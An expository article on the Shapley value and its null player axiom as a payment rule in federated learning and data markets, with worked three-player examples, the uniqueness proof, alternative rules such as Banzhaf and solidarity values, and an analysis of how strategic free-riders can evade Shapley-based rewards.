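# Shapley values, the null player axiom and free-riding among data contributors

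## Dividing the reward of a jointly trained model

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in the field of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the result. The rule gives each participant the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. A participant who adds nothing to any group therefore receives nothing, which game theorists call the null player property. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers have used the Shapley value to price training data and to score organisations that train a model together. Many of them also regard the null player property as a protection against free-riders, who take a reward or the finished model without supplying the data or work expected in return.

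Medicine shows the need for such a rule. Suppose that several hospitals hold scans of the same group of diseases. No single hospital has enough scans to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy rules keep the hospitals from pooling them. If they manage to train one model together and license it, they have to divide the income. Equal shares would overpay a hospital that supplied very few scans. Shares by number of scans would underpay a hospital that held a few hundred rare cases the model could not have learned from anyone else. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, design their scoring method for such a hospital. Its contribution looks unusual next to the others, and they argue that the usual defences against bad data suppress it because they treat outliers as attacks.

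Banks with separate records of fraud would face the same problem. So do sellers in a data market. In *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), a buyer pays for better predictions, and the market has to decide how to divide the payment among the sellers. Rival pharmaceutical companies have trained models together in MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025), Pejo, Biczok and colleagues use it as their example of cooperation between competitors and warn that such an effort could collapse without an effective way to share the surplus.

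MELLODDY did not pay by contribution, though. According to *Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach, 2023), its members received European Union funding unrelated to what each had added to the model, and the people whose phones helped to train Google's Gboard keyboard received nothing beyond the model. Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach expect companies to care more about what they get in return, because they pay to clean their data and train on them, and take a business risk by joining. Companies in a consortium are also few enough to score one by one.

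### One round of federated learning

Most of the schemes discussed here use federated learning, in which participants train a model jointly while each keeps its own data. At the start of each training round, a central server sends the current model to the participants, or clients. Each client trains its copy for a few steps on its own data and returns the result. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging, the server then averages the returned models, weighting each by the number of records its client trained on. The next round starts from that average.

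In a toy example, a model has a single adjustable number, currently 0.50, and three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 records. After local training, the number is 0.60, 0.48 and 0.54 in their respective copies. The server weights each copy by its client's share of the records (1/4, 1/4 and 1/2) and gets 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.54. A client's update is the model it returns minus the model it received, so the three updates are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04.

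If the first client instead skips its training and returns the model unchanged, its update is zero. The server can still average this update with the others, which gives 0.515. The round ends normally, and in the next one the idle client receives the same new model as everyone else. Because the server never sees the data, it has no direct way to tell whether a client trained. In the simplest version of the scheme, it also has to accept the reported record counts without checking them.

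Contribution evaluation is any procedure that gives each client a score for what it added. The Shapley value is one such procedure, and applying it requires describing the training as a game.

### A game with three players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v that assigns a number to every coalition. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the full set and the empty set, which has value 0 by convention. In joint training the players are the clients, and v usually measures how well a model built from a coalition's contributions performs on test data.

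Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, use a small example with three clients, A, B and C, that is handy for testing payment rules:

| Coalition | nobody | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth (v) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

One can read each number as the price, in millions, that a coalition's model would fetch. B alone could sell a model for 1, C alone for 2, and the two together for 3. If A joins them, the price is still 3.

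A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when that player joins it. When C joins A, the worth rises from 0 to 2, so C's marginal contribution to that coalition is 2. In this game, C adds 2 to any coalition it joins, and B always adds 1. Player A adds 0 to every coalition, including the empty one, so it is a null player. Giving each player what it adds divides the total of 3 exactly, with 1 for B, 2 for C and nothing for A. The Shapley value gives the same division.

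In practice, different owners' records usually overlap. Suppose that C's database already contained everything B has. B and C together would then be worth 2 instead of 3, and B's marginal contribution would be 1 if B joined first and 0 if C was already there. Neither figure is obviously the right basis for B's reward. Shapley's solution is to average a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join.

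The table records results but not effort, so A could equally be a client that never trained or a clinic that trained honestly on scans too blurred to help anyone. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists honest nodes whose redundant or noisy data do little for the model separately from "passive nodes" that skip effective training and upload arbitrary or outdated updates. A payment rule based only on v treats the two alike whenever their marginal contributions are the same.

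### Passive and strategic free-riders

Free-riding harms honest participants even when no money changes hands. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with ten clients and with zero, one, three or five free-riders. They found that free-riders slow the model's convergence, so the others have to use more time and computing power. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists a lack of data, privacy concerns and too little computing power as reasons for free-riding. Recasens and colleagues distinguish clients that have neither data nor computing power from those that have both but withhold them, mostly for economic reasons. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) covers clients that own data and may train honestly in the early rounds before they stop.

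For a payment rule, how a client chooses its submission matters more than what it owns. A passive free-rider sends something useless, such as the unchanged model, zeros or an update left over from an earlier round, and accepts whatever payment results. A strategic free-rider chooses its submission to get paid.

Papers differ on whether sending random noise counts as passive or strategic free-riding. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) groups noise with zeros and stale updates as "zero effort". Jaramillo Velez and colleagues regard it as a sign of strategy, since a client that injects noise avoids the zeros that would give it away. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes plain free-riding, where the client sends back the model it received, from disguised free-riding, where it adds a small perturbation first. It seems reasonable to classify noise by its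 purpose, as passive if it merely stands in for an update and strategic if the client has tuned it to look like the result of training.

Contributors receive two rewards, the payment and the model. Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a payment of zero has little effect on a free-rider who still receives the global model every round, since among companies that model is arguably worth more than any single payment. Even a perfect payment rule would not solve this part of the problem.

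### The claim that Shapley payment prevents free-riding

Nobody disputes that the Shapley value gives A no reward. People often go on to claim that the rule prevents free-riding because it gives nothing to contributors who add nothing, and this broader claim is worth testing.

Zhao and colleagues designed SI-ChainFL for Chinese high-speed rail, where train stations and weather stations jointly forecast passenger numbers. They note that a participant with no marginal gain has a Shapley value of 0, as the null player axiom requires, and conclude that paying by Shapley value will encourage participation, "effectively preventing free rider attacks". In their experiments, free-riders copy updates from earlier rounds and upload them as their own. With 90 per cent of clients doing this on the rail data, SI-ChainFL reached 88.63 per cent accuracy, against 10.64 per cent for plain federated averaging.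 But another baseline, FedEdge, reached 87.91 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues describe it only as a way to speed up aggregation through nearby nodes. Accuracy also shows only how much the free-riders damaged the model, not how much they would have earned.

Their theoretical guarantees depend heavily on assumptions, including that a client's estimated Shapley score tends to rise with its true marginal gain and that malicious clients rarely get high scores. Both are plausible for a client that replays old updates, but a strategic free-rider by definition tries to make them false.

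Cheng and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe free-riding as a threat to the economic survival of federated learning and call the Shapley value "the canonical solution". *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to language models trained to offer a user several suggestions at once, where the set is worth as much as its best member. Ordinary training rewards every suggestion equally, so bad ones get credit for a good one. Under the Shapley-based rule, if one suggestion in three is right, it gets a reward of 3 and the two wrong ones get 0, whereas the ordinary method would give 1 to each. Ai, Pan and colleagues write that this "eliminates the free-rider problem". That claim is fairly safe in their setting, because a suggestion can't influence its own rating, but a company in a training consortium may be able to influence how its contribution is rated.

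Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach had already questioned the larger claim. They held that any rule with the null player property deals with null updates but not with more sophisticated attacks.

### What a strategic participant can change

The null player property gives A zero based only on the eight numbers in the table. A strategic participant can try to change those numbers through the update it sends, the number of identities it uses, or what it reports to the evaluator, whereas a passive free-rider does not.

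A can raise its score most directly through the update it sends, because the worth of every coalition that contains A depends on that update. Pejo and colleagues consider rational clients, who weigh the quality of the model against their own score and the scores of others. They construct updates meant to raise the sender's score while leaving the model's performance largely intact. If A finds an update that raises its measured worth on its own from 0 to 1, it is no longer a null player, and the null player axiom no longer assigns it a reward of zero. It remains open whether the rise in measured worth corresponds to anything B and C would want to pay for.

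If one owner registers twice, the three-player game becomes a four-player game with sixteen coalitions instead of eight. A gains nothing by doing this, because A is a null player and both of its identities earn zero. An owner whose data overlap with somebody else's can gain, however, and *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example of a seller who raises her Shapley payment by listing a copy of her own data. It is therefore odd that *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) presents Shapley's properties as particularly important where adversarial parties might join as several participants. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment rule can be both exactly Shapley-fair and immune to unrestricted use of false names.

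When the evaluator depends on participants for its numbers, they can misreport them. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines this risk in data valuation with the Shapley value. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues examine a simpler score, leave-one-out, in systems that use secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides each client's update from the server. A player's leave-one-out score is the worth of the full group minus its worth without that player. Under secure aggregation, only A can work out how good the model would have been without A, so A computes its own score and sends it in. In the three-player game, A's true score is 3 − 3 = 0. If A reports that B and C would have reached only 2 without it, its score becomes 1, and the server has no figure of its own to check this against.

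## The Shapley value and what the null player axiom says

Computing a Shapley value takes only arithmetic once someone has fixed the worth of every coalition. Pick a player i in a game with n players. For each coalition S that leaves i out, take i's marginal contribution, multiply it by a weight that depends on the size of S, and add up the results:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

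Here φᵢ(v) is player i's payment in the game v, S ∪ {i} is the coalition S with i added, and s is the number of players in S. The sum covers every coalition without i, including the empty one. There are n! (n factorial) orders in which n players can line up, so 3! = 6. The weight is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

That reading of the weight leads back to the joining-order form of the rule, in which a player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all n! orders. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), gives this form beside the subset formula.

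With three players, the Shapley value weights a player's contribution by 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either of the other players alone, and 1/3 for joining both. In the original game of A, B and C, each player's contribution is the same whichever coalition it joins, so any weighted average gives payments of 0, 1 and 2.

The choice of weights matters when a player's marginal contributions differ. In the variant with overlapping records, where B and C together are worth only 2, the six joining orders look like this:

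| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The subset formula also gives B a value of 1/2, from 1/3 × 1 for joining nobody, 1/6 × 1 for joining A, and nothing for joining C or the pair A and C. In effect, B and C split the million that their shared records are worth, and C keeps the million that only its records can earn.

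### Four axioms

There are many other ways to average marginal contributions, and many payment rules don't use them at all. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, state the axioms as follows, where N is the full set of players.

Efficiency requires the payments to add up to v(N), the worth of the full group. Symmetry requires equal payments for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are combined by adding each coalition's two worths, each player's payment in the combined game equals the sum of that player's payments in the separate games. For example, if a consortium of hospitals sells one model for reading chest scans and another for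 reading skin scans, each hospital gets the same total whether the members divide the two incomes separately or together. The fourth axiom is the null player property.

Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, has only three axioms because one of them, the carrier axiom, combines efficiency with the null player property. A carrier is a coalition that contains every player who affects the worth of any coalition. Formally, D is a carrier if the worth of any coalition S equals the worth of those members of S who also belong to D. The axiom requires the members of any carrier to receive v(N) in total. In the original three-player game, {B, C} is a carrier because A never changes the worth of a coalition, and {A, B, C} is also a carrier. So B and C must receive 3 in total, and A, B and C must also receive 3 in total, which leaves 0 for A. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls the carrier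 axiom "efficiency", so a list that seems to omit the null player property may contain it under that name.

In the introduction to his 1953 paper, Shapley asks how players can evaluate the prospect of having to play a game, which they need to do whenever one game leads to another. A consortium dividing its income has a different purpose. Shapley's value measures what a position in a game is worth, so a position from which nobody can change any outcome is worth nothing, whatever the person in it deserves. Shapley also adopted the assumption of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, that games are "adequately represented by their characteristic functions", the older name for v. This assumption is much stronger in joint training, where somebody has to produce v by building and testing models.

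### The uniqueness proof

The standard proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms breaks a game into simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game U(T), a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every player in T and 0 otherwise. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition T. Narahari proves that any game is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weight of U(T) is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside T, so the weights can be calculated in order of coalition size, starting with single players.

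In the game with overlapping records, {B} has weight 1, {C} has weight 2, and {B, C} has weight 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. Every coalition that contains A has weight 0. The game is therefore U(B) + 2 × U(C) − U(B, C).

In U(B, C), B and C together earn 1 and A is irrelevant. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must set A's payment at 0, because A is a null player. This is the only step in the proof that uses the null player axiom. Efficiency then leaves the whole 1 for B and C, and symmetry gives them 1/2 each. With a weight of −1 instead of 1, the same steps give −1/2 each. In general, each required player gets the weight of T divided by the number of players in T, and everyone else gets nothing.

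By additivity, each player's total payment is the sum of its payments in the pieces. B receives 1 from U(B) and −1/2 from the overlap, for a total of 1/2. C receives 2 − 1/2 = 3/2, and A receives 0. These are the averages in the table. The Shapley formula satisfies the axioms, and it is the only rule that does, because the axioms fix the payments in every piece of every game.

The decomposition also shows that a null player does not affect anyone else's payment. Every coalition that contains a null player has weight zero, so B and C earn the same whether or not A takes part.

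Shapley proved his theorem for superadditive games, as *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* points out. In these games, two groups with no members in common are worth at least as much together as apart. Joint training often breaks this condition because contributors' records overlap. B and C, for example, are worth 2 together, while their separate values add up to 3. The proof by unanimity games does not need superadditivity. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value uniquely even when applied only to the game at hand, its subgames (the same game with only some of the players active) and the games that result from adding and subtracting these.

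### Equal division

If the consortium dropped the null player axiom and kept the other three, it could pay everyone v(N)/n, an equal share of the total. This rule is efficient because the n shares add up to v(N), and it satisfies symmetry because everyone receives the same amount. It is additive because an equal share of two combined totals is the sum of the two equal shares. In the original game, A, B and C would each receive 1.

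Without the null player axiom, the proof has a gap at U(B, C). The remaining axioms require only that B and C get the same amount and that all three payments add up to 1. A could receive any amount x, with (1 − x)/2 for each of the others. Equal division sets x at 1/3, and the null player axiom sets it at 0. Efficiency, symmetry and additivity are all compatible with paying a full share to a client that did no training, so anyone who cites Shapley's fairness axioms as a reason to pay that client nothing is relying on the null player axiom.

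### An "if" that covers every coalition

Under the null player axiom, φᵢ(v) = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S that leaves out i. This condition consists of four equations with three players and 512 with ten, and the axiom applies only if all of them hold. When v comes from accuracy on a test set, a useless client will seldom satisfy all 512 exactly, because even random changes to a model tend to flip a few predictions.

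The null player axiom places no limit on what a rule may pay to a player who is almost null. For example, a rule that divides v(N) equally among the non-null players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but not additivity. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues use the same split as a fallback in one of their counterexamples. If A's worth on its own rises from 0 to 0.001 and nothing else in the original game changes, A is no longer null, and its payment jumps from 0 to 1.

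The Shapley value has no such jump because it is an average. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the plain average of n numbers, which are the player's average marginal contributions to coalitions of each size from 0 to n − 1. The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so if every marginal contribution lies between −e and e, the payment does too. In the example, A would receive 0.001 ÷ 3, about 0.0003.

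The same form shows where a single nonzero marginal contribution would affect the value most. With ten clients, the empty coalition and the coalition of all nine other clients each carry a tenth of the total weight, while any particular coalition of four carries 1/1260. So a client whose update looks useful on its own but adds nothing when combined with other clients' updates still receives a tenth of its stand-alone worth.

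The bound protects a small consortium well but is much weaker in a large one. If 1,000 clients share 3 million, the average payment is 3,000, a thousandth of the total. A free-rider whose measured marginal contributions never exceed a thousandth of the total could still earn as much as the average honest client.

Honest clients also become harder to tell from null ones as the group grows. Tamine and colleagues keep one data owner fixed, draw the others at random from a common population, and assume that a model's quality depends smoothly on the mix of data behind it. The fixed owner's Shapley value then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, times a factor that measures how far its data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the model. For an owner with typical data this factor is zero, and its Shapley value is of order 1/n. No cut-off near zero would cleanly separate such an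 owner from a free-rider whose measured value is slightly raised by noise.

### What the axiom leaves out

The axiom gives every null player a value of zero, but other players can get zero too. Suppose two hospitals, i and j, can each build a model worth 1, but they label diseases in incompatible ways, so their joint model is worthless. Then v(i) = v(j) = 1 and v(ij) = 0. Each hospital adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Yet neither hospital is a null player, and both hold data that somebody would buy.

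In games where no player ever lowers a coalition's worth, a player with a Shapley value of zero must be a null player. The value is a positively weighted average of the player's marginal contributions, and if none of them is negative, the average can be zero only if they are all zero. In joint training, however, one client's update can make the combined model worse, so a server that expels clients because their score is zero may expel some with useful data.

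Because v measures results and not effort, the symmetry axiom requires equal payments for two clinics that add the same amount to every coalition, even if one spent ten times as much on cleaning its scans. To reward the extra work, a consortium has to pay for it separately from the Shapley value or give up symmetry.

The formula's result also does not depend on where a contribution came from. In the game with overlapping records, B earns 1/2 whether it collected its records from its own patients or obtained a copy of part of C's database. C earns 3/2 in both cases, down from the 2 it would earn without the overlap. Most people would want to treat the two cases differently, but the formula gives the same result because both produce the same v.

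Finally, the axioms take v as given, regardless of who supplied its numbers. Suppose the evaluator of the original game records A's stand-alone worth as 1 when it is really 0. A's payment rises by 1/3, and B and C lose 1/6 each, yet the payments still satisfy all four axioms for the false table. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* makes a similar point about the list of players. Its analysis treats Shapley's guarantees as properties of "a fixed cooperative game", which changes when one provider turns into several.

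Basteck and Huettner (2023) show that the Shapley value resists some kinds of manipulation. They keep efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and replace additivity with two conditions. No group may gain by moving worth around among its own subgroups, and no group may gain from having a lower worth. Only the Shapley value meets all these requirements. The result is useful when a group might hide its strength, but it gives no protection against a player who exaggerates, as A's extra 1/3 shows.

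### Semivalues and the Banzhaf value

Some rules keep the null player property but do not require the payments to add up to the total value. A semivalue is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the number of players and the size of the coalition. Dubey, Neyman and Weber described this class in 1981. A null player gets zero under any semivalue because all of its marginal contributions are zero. The near-null bound also holds, as before, because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

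The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. The best-known alternative, the Banzhaf value, gives every coalition the same weight, which is 1/4 with three players and 1/512 with ten. Suppose ten hospitals hold identical records, so every non-empty coalition is worth 1. Each hospital adds 1 to the empty coalition and nothing to any other. Its Shapley value is 1/10, and the ten payments add up to 1. Its Banzhaf value is 1/512, so the ten together receive about 2 per cent of the income.

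Banzhaf values can also add up to more than the group earns. If three players earn 1 when at least two of them cooperate and nothing otherwise, each player raises the earnings from 0 to 1 in two of the four coalitions that include it. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 1/2, and the three total 1.5, although the group earns only 1.

A consortium can rescale the Banzhaf payments to match its income, and null players still get nothing. But the rescaled rule is efficient and symmetric, so by the uniqueness theorem it can't be additive. Beta-Shapley, another family of semivalues, has two parameters that shift weight between small and large coalitions. The leave-one-out score is an extreme case, with all the weight on the coalition of everyone else. It gives B nothing in the game with overlapping records, because C already has everything B could add, and would give nothing to any of the ten identical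 hospitals.

The Banzhaf value is not efficient, so some other property is needed to single it out. According to Besner, several characterisations use 2-efficiency, which requires that when two players merge into one, the merged player receives the sum of what the two received separately. An owner therefore cannot raise its Banzhaf payment by splitting in two, but it can sometimes raise its Shapley payment that way.

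### Rules that pay null players

Other rules still divide the exact total but weaken or replace the null player axiom, usually for the sake of solidarity. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object that the axiom, taken at face value, would justify excluding unemployed people from social security benefits. A training consortium may have a similar reason to pay a clinic whose carefully prepared scans happened to add nothing.

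The simplest compromise between the two rules is an egalitarian Shapley value, which pays each player α times the equal share plus (1 − α) times its Shapley value, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 in the original game, A gets 0.2, B gets 1 and C gets 1.8. A fifth of the income is divided equally, so a free-rider gets as much of that part as anyone else.

The main theorem of Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues replaces the null player axiom with a weaker one called null player neutrality. It lets a null player's payment depend on the total that the group earns, but not on the worth of smaller coalitions. In the proof by unanimity games, this means that players who aren't required always get the same amount x, whoever the required players are. The rules that satisfy the axioms are exactly the mixtures of equal division and the Shapley value, where equal division has weight α = n × x.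 The full null player axiom makes α zero, which leaves only the Shapley value.

Their theorem also allows values of α outside the range from 0 to 1. At α = −0.2, A pays 0.2 into the pot, B still gets 1 and C gets 2.2. This works like an entry fee for people who add nothing, which might appeal to a consortium worried about free-riders, but it would also charge the clinic with the blurred scans. *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) excludes these fees with a milder axiom, which requires that a null player never get a negative payment when the group's total is not negative. It also strengthens symmetry, so that a more productive player never gets less than a less productive one. Together with the other standard axioms, these two conditions leave exactly the mixtures with α between 0 and 1.

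The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik introduced in 1994, replaces a player's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members. When A joins B and C, the three members' marginal contributions are 0, 1 and 2, so A gets credit for 1. Over all its coalitions, A earns 7/12 without adding anything:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
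| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Egalitarian Shapley value, α = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Solidarity value | 7/12 | 1 | 17/12 |
| Equal division | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture with α = −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

*Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) changes the null player axiom so that it gives zero to nullifying players instead of null ones. A player is nullifying if every coalition that contains it is worth zero. With the other three axioms unchanged, equal division is the only rule that satisfies all four.

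The proof uses another set of simple games, in which one coalition is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. If that coalition is not the full group, every outsider is nullifying and gets zero. The members are symmetric and have a total of zero to share, so they get zero too. If the coalition is the full group, everyone gets 1/n.

In joint training, a nullifying player is a saboteur whose update ruins every model that includes it. If such a player replaces A in the original game, B and C can still earn 3 without it, but the full group earns 0. Equal division then pays everyone 0. The Shapley value charges the saboteur 1.5 and pays B 0.5 and C 1, which seems a better response to sabotage if the consortium can collect the money.

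A third version comes from Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*. Any coalition that contains a dummifying player is worth only what its members could earn separately. If the axiom gives such a player its stand-alone worth, the result is equal surplus division, in which each player gets what it could earn alone plus an equal share of the remaining gain or loss. In the original game there is nothing left to split, so the payments are 0, 1 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. With overlapping records, the stand-alone worths add up to 3 but the group earns only 2. Each player bears a third of the loss, so A, which had nothing to do with the overlap, has to pay 1/3.

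### Young's characterisation by marginal contributions

In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young published a characterisation of the Shapley value that uses neither the null player axiom nor additivity. The working paper behind it, Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if none of a player's marginal contributions is lower in one game than in another with the same players, its payment must not be lower either.

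Young derives the null player property in two steps. First, in a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry gives all players the same payment, and efficiency makes that payment zero. Second, a null player's marginal contributions in any other game are all zero, just as they are in the all-zero game. Strong monotonicity therefore applies in both directions between the two games, so the player's payment must be zero in both.

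Equal division fails this test. A's marginal contributions are zero in both the all-zero game and the original three-player game, but its equal share is 0 in the first and 1 in the second because B and C produce value there. The egalitarian Shapley values with α above zero fail for the same reason.

Young notes that the proof needs only a weaker condition than strong monotonicity, namely that a player's payment depend only on its own marginal contributions. In the original game, A has four: what it is worth alone, and what it adds to B, to C, and to B and C together. As long as the set of players stays the same, A can earn more than zero only if at least one of these four measured numbers rises above zero. A's worth alone carries a third of the weight and is the only one that does not depend on the contribution of B or C.

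## How a training run is turned into a game

The axioms require a worth for every coalition, but joint training gives only one, because the consortium trains a single model with everyone's help. Nobody knows how good a model B and C would have made without A. To find the missing worths, an evaluator (usually the server) has to produce a model for every smaller coalition and score it on test data. It can have those models trained from scratch or assemble them from updates the clients have already sent.

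### The retraining game

In the retraining game, a coalition's worth is the measured performance of a model trained from scratch on the coalition's data. Ghorbani and Zou introduced this approach for ordinary centralised training in *What is your data worth?* (2019) and called the resulting values Data Shapley values. The players can be single records or whole sources of records. A source's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data, so the same records can be worth a lot in one project and little in another.

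In one experiment by Ghorbani and Zou, which resembles a consortium of hospitals, the players were 22 British health centres and the models predicted colon, skin and breast cancer from patient records. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. Nothing suggests that the records were wrong. Yet if payments had followed the Shapley values, Nottingham would have owed money, unlike a centre that contributed no records.

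Twenty-two players form more than four million coalitions, and each needs its own training run. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling. They draw a random joining order, add the sources one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. Once performance comes within a set tolerance of the full model's, they stop retraining and count the remaining changes in that order as zero. A source's average change over many orders approximates its Shapley value. In federated learning even this usually takes too much computation, because the clients would have to do all the extra training.

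A client with an empty dataset is a null player only if training is repeatable. Neural networks start from random weights and process the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. If the evaluator trains one model for B and C and another for A, B and C, the scores will usually differ a little even when A has no data. Using the same random seed for both runs can remove the difference when A's dataset is empty, but not when it is merely useless, because useless records still affect training.

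### The per-round game

In federated learning, the server normally receives every client's update and can combine them as it likes. *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning* (Song, Tong and Wei, 2019) uses this to avoid retraining. In the earlier toy example, the model stood at 0.50 and three clients with 100, 100 and 200 records sent updates of +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04. To value the first and third clients together, the server averages their updates by record count, which gives +0.06, and tests the model at 0.56. It can do the same for every other coalition without contacting the clients. The paper proposes either calculating Shapley values in every round and adding them up, or storing the updates and calculating the values once at the end.

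In *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020) formally defined a round-by-round game and called each client's share the federated Shapley value, or FedSV. In each round the server selects some of the clients. A coalition's worth is the performance of the current model after the server applies that coalition's combined update. The Shapley formula divides the round's improvement among the selected clients, and clients that weren't selected get zero for that round. Wang and colleagues proved that the null player property holds within each round, so a client gets zero for any round in which its update changes no coalition's performance.

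Models improve fastest in the early rounds, so the clients selected then get the most credit. Wang and colleagues identified clients with wrong labels more easily after rescaling each round's credit to the same size, but the rescaled credit no longer adds up to the model's total value. Without rescaling, a client could train honestly for a few rounds, stop, and keep most of its credit.

Selection also makes a client's value depend on luck. Two clients with identical data can receive different values if the server picks one in round 2 and the other in round 20. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) shows that FedSV can violate symmetry in this setting. FedSV matches the classical Shapley value if training lasts a single round and the server selects every client.

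The per-round game takes less computation than the retraining game, but it also measures something different. B's worth "alone" in round 20 is the worth of B's update applied to a model that A and C have been improving for 19 rounds. This is a poor guide to the model B could have trained by itself, which matters if B is deciding whether to leave the consortium.

### The cost of approximation

The per-round game avoids retraining, but the coalitions' models still have to be tested. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this testing took about 98.5 per cent of the time with ten clients and a dataset of handwritten digits. Its method, Guided Truncation Gradient Shapley, skips most of the tests. If a whole round barely improves the model, every client gets zero for that round. Otherwise the server samples joining orders and stops partway through an order once the remaining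 gain is small. Clients who join first tend to show the largest gains, so the method also rotates clients through the front positions.

On equally sized, similar datasets, the method was 7.4 times as fast as the next fastest. Its estimates stayed within 0.01 of the exact values from the retraining game in four of the five data settings, but not in the one where most of each client's images came from a couple of digits. A consortium whose members hold different kinds of cases, like the hospital with rare diseases, would be in that position.

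Sampling joining orders preserves the null player property. A client that changes no coalition's score adds nothing in any sampled order, so its estimate is exactly zero. For large groups, Wang and colleagues also offer a faster method called group testing, which infers the differences between clients' values from the scores of random coalitions. Group testing gives a null player an estimate close to zero, with some sampling error.

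Sampling may not save work for a small consortium. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of tests that guarantees a given precision. If accuracy is measured from 0 to 1 and all the estimates should fall within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent probability, the formula gives about 1.2 million tests per round for ten clients. Ten clients have only 1,024 coalitions, so the server can test them all. For 30 clients, the formula gives about 4 million tests, far fewer than the roughly one billion coalitions.

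Recent work has reduced the computation much further. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025), one of several attempts to improve sampling, builds on the finding that some combinations of datasets affect the final values much more than others. In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026) timed 100 rounds of training on two image datasets. Plain training took 481 seconds, training with FedSV took 48,283 seconds (more than 13 hours), and training with their method took 985 seconds. Their method scores each training record by how well the change it causes aligns with the change that would improve the model on validation data, then follows the effect through later rounds. The clients calculate and upload the immediate part of that score, so some of the time saved depends on trusting them.

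The HGS-Shapley method of Cheng and colleagues does the testing on the server. It groups clients with similar updates, forming about √N groups for N clients, and estimates each group's Shapley value by sampling. It then divides each group's payment among its members by how well their updates align with the validation data. On chest X-rays, this took under 15 seconds, while truncated sampling took more than five hours.

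Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.93 with exact Shapley values, so their method puts clients in nearly the right order. But the order doesn't determine how much each client should be paid. The rule for splitting a group's payment deliberately exaggerates differences between clients, and at the paper's chosen setting a standout client can get 148 times as much as an average client in the same group.

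### Leave-one-out and similarity scores

The leave-one-out score needs only one test per client and one for the full group, so ten clients need 11 tests. It satisfies the null player property, symmetry and additivity, as every semivalue does. Ghorbani and Zou use these three conditions to define a fair valuation, and they reject the leave-one-out score on the mistaken ground that it breaks them. It fails only efficiency, which is not on their list.

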